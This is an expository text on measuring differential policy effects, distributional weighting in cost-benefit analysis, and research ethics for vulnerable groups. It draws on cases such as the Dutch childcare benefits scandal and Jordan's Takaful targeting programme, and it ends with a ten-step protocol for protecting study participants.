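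This applies when the software predicts the outcome. When it predicts people's race, calibrated probabilities can still give the wrong racial gap, as the loan example with two surnames showed. Relying on guessed race also limits an audit. According to *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025), no method can guarantee that errors cancel within each group without true data on who belongs to it.

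The standards conflict again if a city uses the scores to choose households for aid. The economist can't settle this conflict with a better estimate, but she can publish both error rates and the calibration results so that officials know what they are choosing.

### Whom a policy helps

Once the measurements are sound, a researcher can ask whether the policy affected some groups differently. The simplest method is a *subgroup analysis*. In a randomised trial of a training course, for example, she takes the average earnings of women who got a place and subtracts the average earnings of women who did not, then does the same for men.

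Suppose a trial estimates that a course raises men's earnings by $1,000 and women's by $600, each with a standard error of $400. To claim that the effects differ, a researcher has to test the difference between them. That difference is $400, with a standard error of about $570, so the trial provides almost no evidence that the effects differ. But because the effect is statistically significant for men and not for women, a hurried reader may conclude that the course works only for men.

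Outside randomised trials, a regression's control variables can create a false difference between groups. A regression may control for work experience but assume that experience raises pay equally for women and men. If it raises men's pay more, and people who take the course tend to have more experience, the course's estimated effect on men's pay will include part of their return to experience. Researchers can avoid this by letting the effect of each control differ by group. Feigenberg, Ost and Qureshi, in *Omitted Variable Bias in Interacted Models*, say that economists often overlook this problem, and show that it matters by re-estimating 205 results from 17 papers in the *American Economic Review*.

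Subgroup averages can also hide differences within a group. *Quantile treatment effects* compare the whole distribution of outcomes with and without the policy. The effect at the tenth percentile, for example, is the tenth percentile of earnings among people with a place on the course minus that among people without one. A course that raises the median but lowers the tenth percentile has made low earnings lower, even if average earnings rose.

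Quantile effects don't show whether such a course harmed the people who would have earned least without it. Suppose a reform raises one worker's pay from $10,000 to $20,000 and cuts another's from $20,000 to $10,000. The distribution of pay is the same as before, so every quantile effect is zero, although one worker has lost half her income. Quantile effects show what happened to particular people only if the policy leaves everyone's rank unchanged, and a single trial can't confirm that.

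### Too many groups and too few people

Testing many groups produces false positives. If a course affects everyone equally and a researcher runs 20 independent tests for differences at the usual 5% threshold, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Fink, McConnell and Vollmer (2014), in *Testing for heterogeneous treatment effects in experimental data*, found that economists very often test whether effects in field experiments differ between groups, and that the usual decision rules are likely to produce many false discoveries.

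The oldest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 20 tests lower it from 5% to 0.25%. This reduces false findings, but a test that had an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the old threshold has only a 41% chance at the new one. List, Shaikh and Xu (2016), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Experimental Economics*, offer a correction with more power that handles several outcomes, subgroups and treatments together. Guarding against false alarms still makes it easier to overlook harm to a small group. When harm is the main concern, the researcher should publish the estimate and its interval even if the result misses the threshold.

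Small groups are a problem even if a researcher runs only one test. When a sample divides equally into two groups, the difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many people. Studies of American state policies can't enlarge their samples this way because there are only 50 states. *State policy heterogeneity analyses* (2026) calculates that even if 25 randomly chosen states adopted a policy, a study could reliably detect only effects larger than 0.8 standard deviations. Splitting the states into two equal groups raises that minimum to about 1.2, so a finding of "no difference between rich and poor states" is often weak evidence that no difference exists.

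*Preregistration* deals with selective searching. The researcher publishes her list of subgroups before she sees the results, so readers know how many she tested. Medical journals and the American drug regulator require this for trials, and economists can file such plans in a registry run by the American Economic Association. *Assessment of evidence against homogeneity in exhaustive subgroup treatment effect plots* (2026) considers planned analyses with large enough samples generally more reliable than exploratory ones. For other analyses, it recommends first testing whether the effects differ across all the subgroups by more than chance would produce. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) reports that the medical statistician Richard Peto advised researchers always to do subgroup analyses but never to believe them.

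Preregistration doesn't create more data about small groups, and a researcher can't list a group she hasn't thought of. If a course turns out to harm single fathers but her plan named only women and men, she has no confirmatory test for single fathers. She can report the finding as exploratory and test it in the next trial.

The best available count suggests that most experiments in leading economics journals don't look for differences between groups. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, reviewed 189 randomised trials published in five top journals since 2006 and found that 76 (40%) reported at least one subgroup analysis. Those subgroups could be defined by any characteristic people had before the trial, so the share that reported results by race, gender or class can't be higher than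 40%. The count covers only experiments, and the version of the paper with this figure dates from 2019. There seems to be no similar count of how often economists publish their software's error rates by group.

### Letting software find the groups

Chernozhukov and colleagues object that using only preregistered groups wastes much of the information that researchers collect. They propose letting a machine-learning model search for people whom a policy affects differently, while testing what it finds on people it hasn't seen. In a randomised trial, the method works like this:

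1. Divide the participants at random into two halves.
2. Use one half to train a model that predicts the policy's effect on each person from characteristics such as age, income and schooling.
3. Apply the model to the other half and sort those people into, say, five groups, from the smallest predicted effect to the largest.
4. Within each group, compare the actual outcomes of people who did and didn't get the policy.
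5. Compare the characteristics of the groups with the largest and smallest effects.
6. Repeat with many random divisions and report the median results, with wider margins to allow for the luck of the division.

Researchers repeat the division because someone who reported only one could keep trying until she found one that supported her view. The fourth step guards against a poor model, because the model only sorts people and the reported effects come from real outcomes. If the model's predictions are useless, the five groups will show similar effects, and the researcher will miss real differences rather than invent false ones. Similar effects across the groups therefore don't prove that everyone gained equally.

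Imai and Li (2025), in *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects"*, praise the method but prefer their own way of calculating the margins of error, which relies only on random assignment, random sampling and random splitting. Both teams accept that the model doesn't have to be right.

The results of the fifth step are easy to misread. Suppose women make up half of a trial's participants but 70% of the one-fifth with the smallest effects. Women may still gain as much as men on average, because other women may have gained a lot. A researcher who wants to know the effect on women has to estimate it directly.

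### Adding up gains and losses

Researchers can't tell from even a clear table of gains and losses alone whether a policy is worthwhile. Suppose a reform costs the poorest fifth of people $100 each and gives everyone else $50 each. The mean gain is 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 50 = $20, so the reform passes a standard cost-benefit test.

*Distributional weights* count a dollar for more when it goes to, or comes from, a poorer person:

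weight = (reference income / group's income)^elasticity

The elasticity describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. At an elasticity of 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them. Suppose the poorest fifth have a quarter of everyone else's income, and the others' income is the reference. The results are:

| Elasticity | Weight on the poorest fifth | Weighted mean gain |
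|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1.0 | $20 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | $0 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | −$40 |
| 1.3 | 6.1 | −$81 |
| 1.4 | 7.0 | −$99 |

At an elasticity of 1.4, the poorest people's loss is multiplied by about seven, and a mean gain of $20 becomes a weighted mean loss of about $99. The weighted mean changes from a gain to a loss at an elasticity of 0.5. Reporting this threshold is useful because readers who disagree about the right elasticity may still agree on whether it is above or below 0.5.

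### The official rules

In the United States, Circular A-4 guides federal agencies in assessing the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version calls for a separate description of distributional effects and offers no weights. In April 2023, the Office of Management and Budget proposed a revision that included weighting. According to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the final version of November 2023 kept weighting and used an elasticity of 1.4. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* that weighting was optional.

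The option lasted little more than a year. An executive order of January 2025 directed the OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one, so American agencies again describe who gains and who loses without weighting the totals.

That leaves a gap for rules on taxes and benefits, which mainly move money from one person to another. An unweighted total counts a transfer of $100 as zero, whoever pays it. In November 2026, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argued that the White House should exempt such rules from its required cost-benefit analysis because the analysis gives little useful guidance on many of them (Speck, 2026, in *Leiserson & Bryant*).

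Britain has kept weighting. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), its guide to assessing public spending and regulation, sets the elasticity at 1.3 and uses the national median income as the reference. Analysts adjust household incomes for household size. They need only describe small distributional effects, but for a policy with very large ones, or one meant to redistribute, they must estimate how it changes each group's welfare. Analysts who use weights must also show the unweighted figures. The guide also tells analysts not to reject a proposal just because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a threshold.

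Income weights capture class better than race or gender. A loss to a Black household gets the same weight as a loss to a white household with the same income, and household income doesn't show whether a husband and wife share it. The British guide partly addresses this by asking for separate analysis of groups protected by equality law.

### The case against weighting

In *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function*, Viscusi argues that the 2023 rules turned a test of efficiency into a tool for redistribution, and that society may not share the OMB's view of how much a poor person's dollar should count. Most of the nine experts who reviewed the draft also considered the changes to distributional analysis ill-advised, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025).

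Many economists would rather leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. In the example, gains average $40 per person across the whole population and losses average $20, so the government could adopt the reform and tax the gainers to compensate the losers, leaving everyone better off. If it rejected the reform because of the weighted result, it would lose that chance. This argument is strong when the losers are compensated, but without compensation the poorest fifth lose $100 each.

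The choice of elasticity is also partly a judgement. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates from 1.0 to 1.5 and uses 1.0 to compare costs and benefits in different years, although the main guide uses 1.3 to compare people. In the example, raising the elasticity from 1.0 to 1.5 increases the weighted loss from $40 to $120.

Supporters of distributional weights reply that leaving them out is also a judgement. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that treating every dollar as equal biases the analysis against people on low incomes, because a dollar is worth more to them. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*, would show the net benefits for each group but base the main estimate on ordinary market values. This approach seems right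 for a research paper, since readers can apply their own weights to a table of gains and losses by group but can't recover the table from a single weighted total.

Weights also magnify errors in the data about poor people. If a pipeline overstates the poorest fifth's loss by $20 each, the unweighted mean is wrong by $4 and the weighted one by $28. Errors in income also change the weights. Suppose the poorest fifth earn $10,000 and the others $40,000, but the economist takes both figures from a model that moves incomes 30% of the way towards the average. The model estimates them at $17,200 and $38,200, so the weight on the poorest falls from 7.0 to 3.1, and the weighted loss falls from $99 to $21. She therefore has to correct the incomes before she calculates the weights.

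## What extra care do studies of vulnerable people need?

The people with the most to lose from a study are often the least able to refuse to take part. In research, people are vulnerable if they have little power to refuse, if exposure or a wrong description would hurt them more than it would hurt others, or both. A prisoner may agree to an interview because he hopes it will help his parole. An undocumented worker can refuse an interview, but if she agrees and her answers leak, the government may deport her. Benefit claimants and refugees often face both problems, because the office that asks for their data also decides whether they get money or can stay in the country. Children depend on adults to choose for them. When researchers run a pipeline on existing records, they usually contact nobody, so the people in those records have no chance to refuse.

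### What the American rules require

The American rules grew out of the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hosts the text online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The report uses the example of the Tuskegee study, whose researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men with syphilis to keep observing the disease.

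The Belmont Report sets out three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, so people must receive enough information, understand it and agree without pressure. Beneficence requires researchers to keep risks low and weigh them against the benefits. Justice requires researchers to choose subjects fairly, and not to keep choosing poor people or prisoners because they are easy to reach. These principles don't always settle what to do. Respect for persons can be a reason to let prisoners join a study, since barring them takes a choice away, but also a reason to bar them, since prison life may put pressure on them to volunteer.

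The report gives economists less guidance than it gives doctors. In a footnote, the commission declined to make policy on social experiments, such as a trial of a new benefit, and left the problem to a later body.

The Common Rule turns the principles into regulations for research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an ethics committee called an institutional review board must find that a study minimises risks, chooses its subjects fairly and makes proper arrangements for consent and privacy. The board must take particular care with people "vulnerable to coercion or undue influence", including children, prisoners and economically disadvantaged people. It can waive consent if the study poses minimal risk, would be impracticable without the waiver and would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.

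That wording covers pressure to take part better than it covers harm from exposure. Critics of the revised rule thought its idea of vulnerability was too narrow. A blog post from PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics, replies that boards can still consider other kinds of vulnerability under the requirement to choose subjects fairly.

### Why studies of existing data often escape review

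Under the Common Rule, someone is a human subject only if the researcher interacts with them or uses private information that the researcher can readily link to them. A file of a million benefit claims without names may therefore fall outside the rule, even if the claimants are highly vulnerable.

Some research on identifiable records is also exempt from review. One exemption covers public data, and another covers researchers who record the data without identifiers and neither contact nor re-identify anyone. The Social Security Administration, which holds benefit records, has the same exemptions in its own rules. Federal studies of public benefit programmes are exempt because of their subject, and the agency only has to list them on a public website before the research begins. Research aimed at prisoners cannot use any of these exemptions, but studies of children's existing records can.

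Old records are exempted for good reasons. Asking a million people for permission is rarely practical, and those who replied would differ from those who didn't, which would bias the estimates. Privacy laws and contracts with the data's owner may also still apply to exempt records. But the case for exemption depends on nobody being able to work out whose records they are. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) reports that some commentators doubt the current definition of "identifiable" is still good enough, because AI makes re-identification easier. The Common Rule requires agencies to re-examine the definition at least every four years.

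### Twelve facts about a person

Wang and colleagues counted how many respondents in a public Pew survey file had a combination of characteristics that nobody else in the file shared:

| What someone knows about a respondent | Share of respondents who are unique |
|---|---|
| Four demographic fields | 0.1% |
| Eight survey answers | 18% |
| Four demographic fields and eight survey answers | 90% |
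| Fifteen demographic fields | 95% |

The share jumps when the two sets of facts are combined because the numbers of possible combinations multiply. Four demographic fields with five categories each allow 625 combinations, and eight questions with four possible answers each allow 65,536. Together they allow about 41 million, far more than the number of people in any survey.

A record that is unique in a study's file may not be unique in the country, so someone looking for a particular person may find a stranger with the same characteristics, unless they know that the person took part. They would also need to know the person's answers, which no public register contains, though a relative, an employer or a caseworker may know many of them. The risk is greater for a refugee in a small town, where nationality and age may be enough to identify someone.

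These figures matter to anyone who sends records to a model hosted on a company's computers. The prompt for a synthetic respondent often contains this mixture of demographic facts and earlier answers, so deleting the name isn't enough to make it anonymous, and the company receives the record as a third party. A contract can forbid the company to keep the prompts or train on them, but a researcher can't easily check that it complies. People who agreed to answer a survey may also never have agreed to this use of their answers.

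### What protection costs

A researcher can run a downloadable model on her own machines instead. Wang and colleagues did this with the restricted records of an international survey and used hosted models only on the public Pew data. Local models need suitable computers and people to maintain them, and they may be less accurate. Adding a person's demographic record improved predictions of individual answers about twice as much for GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra, two of the hosted models, as for the typical downloadable model. Running a model locally also doesn't protect people from what the researcher later publishes.

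Sending fewer fields gives respondents little extra protection if their answers are sent too. Cutting the profile from fifteen fields to four lowers the share of unique respondents from 95% to 0.1%, but adding the eight answers raises it back to 90%. Cutting fields also makes comparisons that use the missing fields less accurate. When Wang and colleagues cut the profile to ten fields, the typical model still reproduced 40.0% of the real group differences, down from 41.8%. But the shorter profile left out religion, and the share of religious differences that the model reproduced fell from 23% to 13%.

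Researchers can make some estimates without giving the model a respondent's demographic record. With downloadable models, a profile taken from census data improved estimates for the whole population about as much as the respondent's own profile did. The researcher can keep the real record on her own computer and use it only to sort the answers into groups.

Published tables can expose people too, so statistical offices often suppress small cells, which means leaving out counts below a threshold such as ten. Suppose a village has 43 benefit claimants, of whom 40 are citizens and 3 are refugees. If the office hides only the 3, readers can work it out by subtracting 40 from 43, so the office has to hide a second number as well. If 1,000 villages each have three refugee claimants, the village tables will omit all 3,000. Merging neighbouring villages allows the office to publish counts that include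 them, but loses local detail.

### Harm to people who never took part

Asking participants for consent protects them, but not the other members of their group, whom the findings also affect. Suppose 500 members of a community of 20,000 agree to take part in a study, and a faulty classifier makes benefit fraud look more common among them than it is. Officials may then treat the other 19,500 with suspicion too, although they never agreed to take part. Removing participants' names doesn't prevent this harm, because the findings still identify the group. Even an accurate finding can cause this kind of harm if officials use it to judge individuals.

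The Belmont Report says researchers should weigh risks to "special groups of subjects in society". The Common Rule is narrower and tells review boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the research, such as effects on public policy. This keeps a board from blocking a study because its members dislike where the results might lead, but it also lets a board approve every step of a study without asking how the results will affect the group being studied.

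Indigenous peoples developed the best-known alternative, the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, a community should gain something from research on its data, decide who uses the data and for what, and be able to hold researchers to account. An economist who wants to link a tribal nation's health records to earnings would ask both the nation and the patients for permission. In the United States, asking the nation can be a legal duty, because the Common Rule leaves in force any tribal law that gives people more protection.

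Under community control, leaders could block a finding that would embarrass them but help poorer members. Many groups, such as undocumented workers, also have no recognised body for researchers to ask.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Some of the worst harm comes when a measurement that might serve in a study is used to make decisions about individuals. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a model to score applications for childcare benefit. According to O'Sullivan's *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (2026), the government presented this as replacing officials' discretion with objective scoring.

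Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked. The authority developed it by comparing past applications that were correct with ones that were incorrect. Each risk factor, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, added points to an application's score. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored so high. Families stopped receiving payments as soon as the model selected them.

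The authority described this as a check for inaccuracy, but officials could label a parent a fraudster. An incorrect form is a poor proxy for fraud. Suppose 1% of citizens and 1% of non-citizens commit fraud, while 5% of citizens and 15% of non-citizens make honest mistakes, perhaps because the form is in their second language. A model trained on incorrect forms will learn, correctly, that non-citizens' forms are more often wrong (16% against 6%). An economist could use that model to study which families struggle with the paperwork. But an official who treated every incorrect form from a non-citizen as fraud would be wrong 15 times out of 16.

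The authority also searched its files by nationality. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, it investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Even if everyone in the alert had committed fraud, they would have made up less than 3% of the people investigated.

Poor families had the most to repay, because the scheme had covered up to 96% of their childcare costs. The authority could reclaim everything over a missing signature. When parents it had labelled fraudsters owed more than €3,000, it assumed they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence and refused to let them pay in instalments. Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations, and some lost their homes.

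The Dutch government replied to Amnesty that considering citizenship didn't make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly answers that scoring people by whether they are Dutch is scoring them by nationality. The cabinet had already admitted that the authority was more likely to investigate people with a foreign or second nationality. The state secretary for finance promised at least €30,000 to each wrongly accused parent, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

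A better model would not have prevented all of this. Amnesty also blames harsh rules and a requirement that fraud detection recover enough money to pay for itself. O'Sullivan argues that equal error rates can't fix a system whose purpose is punitive. The problem continued after the scandal. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) reports that a fraud-detection system discriminated against Dutch students. NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling.

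### Takaful in Jordan

Jordan's Takaful programme, which the World Bank helps to finance, uses a score to decide who receives cash. More than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022. The National Aid Fund, the agency in charge, first removes households that don't meet the basic conditions. It then ranks the rest by their estimated income and wealth, based on 57 indicators. The agency has not disclosed the full list or the weights, but it explained several indicators to Human Rights Watch for *Automated Neglect* (2023).

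High electricity use lowers a family's chance of getting money, because the agency takes it as a sign of income. But many poorer families in Amman live in badly insulated flats that cost more to heat. Nearly everyone who discussed electricity with Human Rights Watch used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, while the national median was 300. Owning an old car also counts against a family, even if the family needs it to fetch water.

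The score's definition of a household is also harmful because it counts only Jordanian citizens, and Jordanian women can't pass on their citizenship as men can. A Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and four children therefore counts as a household of one. An economist who used these records to study family size and poverty would underestimate the size of such families.

The application form also distorted the data. Abdelhameed, a father of two, earned 250 dinars a month, paid 140 in rent and had 320 in other expenses. He said he could apply only after lowering his reported expenses to match his income. The agency says applicants may report expenses up to about 20% above their income, and that it set this limit because many had reported high expenses and no income. Even under that limit, he could have reported only about 300 of his 460 dinars in expenses. A researcher who used these forms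 to study debt would find few families spending far more than they earned, because the form did not let them report it.

The agency replied that the indicators measure several dimensions of poverty and that only two exclude a family on their own: a car less than five years old and a business worth at least 3,000 dinars. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective programmes. It also argues that targeting suits governments with little money.

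Human Rights Watch would prefer benefits for everyone in broad categories, such as children and old people, which would make the ranking unnecessary. It cites an estimate that a modest package would cost less than 1% of Jordan's national income in the first year and slightly more than 2% by 2035. Without such benefits, any rule for filling the 120,000 places would turn most applicants away, and the fair comparison is with other feasible rules, as with Togo's Novissi programme. The investigation drew on 70 interviews, 36 of them with Takaful applicants or their families. The interviews show how the indicators fail particular families but can't show how often the ranking misses the poorest.

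The case also shows how weak consent can be. The World Bank says applicants agree before the agency looks at their records. But the agency needs those records to assess applications, so a family that refuses gives up its chance of getting the money. Researchers shouldn't treat that agreement as free consent to a later study.

### Who can change the result

People with inside knowledge of a group can catch mistakes that don't show up in an error table. In *Mapping Poverty Challenges to AI-driven Solutions*, Lein, Borah and colleagues argue that workers should help design the algorithms that affect them, because managers can turn even well-meant systems into tools of control. They describe a platform for about 400 African artisans, where anyone who wants to use an artisan's pictures for generative AI must negotiate directly with that artisan.

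Economists can give the people they study a similar say. A Jordanian mother could have told the designers of Takaful that their definition of a household left out her children. Speakers of a dialect can check a sample of a language model's labels, and the researcher can then use the checked sample to correct the rest. Both kinds of advice are most useful before anyone has seen the results, because nobody can yet choose a category for the result it produces.

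People also need a way to contest a finding. Dutch parents asked which evidence was missing and often got no answer. A researcher can publish her categories and error rates, show the draft to organisations that represent the group, and print their objections next to her reply. This takes time and money, and the people who attend meetings may not represent those who don't. Members of the group should be able to correct a category or a label, but if they could change an estimate just because they disliked it, it would no longer be evidence.

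### The cost of leaving people out

The Belmont Report also warns against responding to these risks by avoiding vulnerable people altogether, since people can lose substantial benefits when research doesn't happen. Suppose undocumented workers make up a fifth of the workforce, and employers underpay 40% of them and 10% of legal workers. The true rate of underpayment is 16%, but a study that leaves out undocumented workers for their own safety will report 10%. A labour inspectorate that relied on it would have too few inspectors and send them to the wrong places.

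Simulated people are a poor substitute for real participants because language models often shrink or reverse real differences between groups. Wang and colleagues found the largest errors for religion and ethnic origin, which European law treats as especially sensitive. In the national identity survey, respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, but six of the eleven downloadable models gave the opposite result. Sending records of religion or ethnic origin to a model may therefore expose sensitive information and produce some of the model's least accurate answers.

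### A protocol

These steps combine the American rules with the lessons of the cases above:

1. **Justify the choice of people.** Explain why the study needs this group and why a less burdened one wouldn't do. If the study leaves a vulnerable group out, explain that too, and say how it could change the estimate.
2. **Ask for review even if the study is exempt.** Because a review board may not weigh effects on policy, write a separate assessment of what each possible finding could do to the group.
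3. **Keep consent separate from services.** Make clear that refusing won't affect anyone's benefits, parole or right to stay. For existing records, check what people knew when they gave the data. For Indigenous data, ask the community's governing body as well.
4. **Settle the categories with members of the group.** Do this before estimating anything, and record any disagreements.
5. **Count who is unique.** Use the full combination of facts in each record, including survey answers and free text.
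6. **Send a model as little as possible.** Wang and colleagues suggest a trial on questions that people have already answered, with and without their demographic records. Among the versions that are accurate enough for the study, choose the one that discloses least, and keep restricted records on local machines.
7. **Measure the errors within the group.** Check enough of its members to correct the estimate, with the help of people who know the group well.
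8. **Protect the published tables.** Suppress or merge small cells, and make sure that nobody can recover them by subtraction.
9. **Invite objections.** Show the draft to people who can speak for the group, and give readers a way to report mistakes after publication.
10. **State what the results can't be used for.** If a score is good enough for averages but not for individuals, say so beside the score and in the terms for sharing the data, so that an agency can't mistake it for a test of who deserves help.
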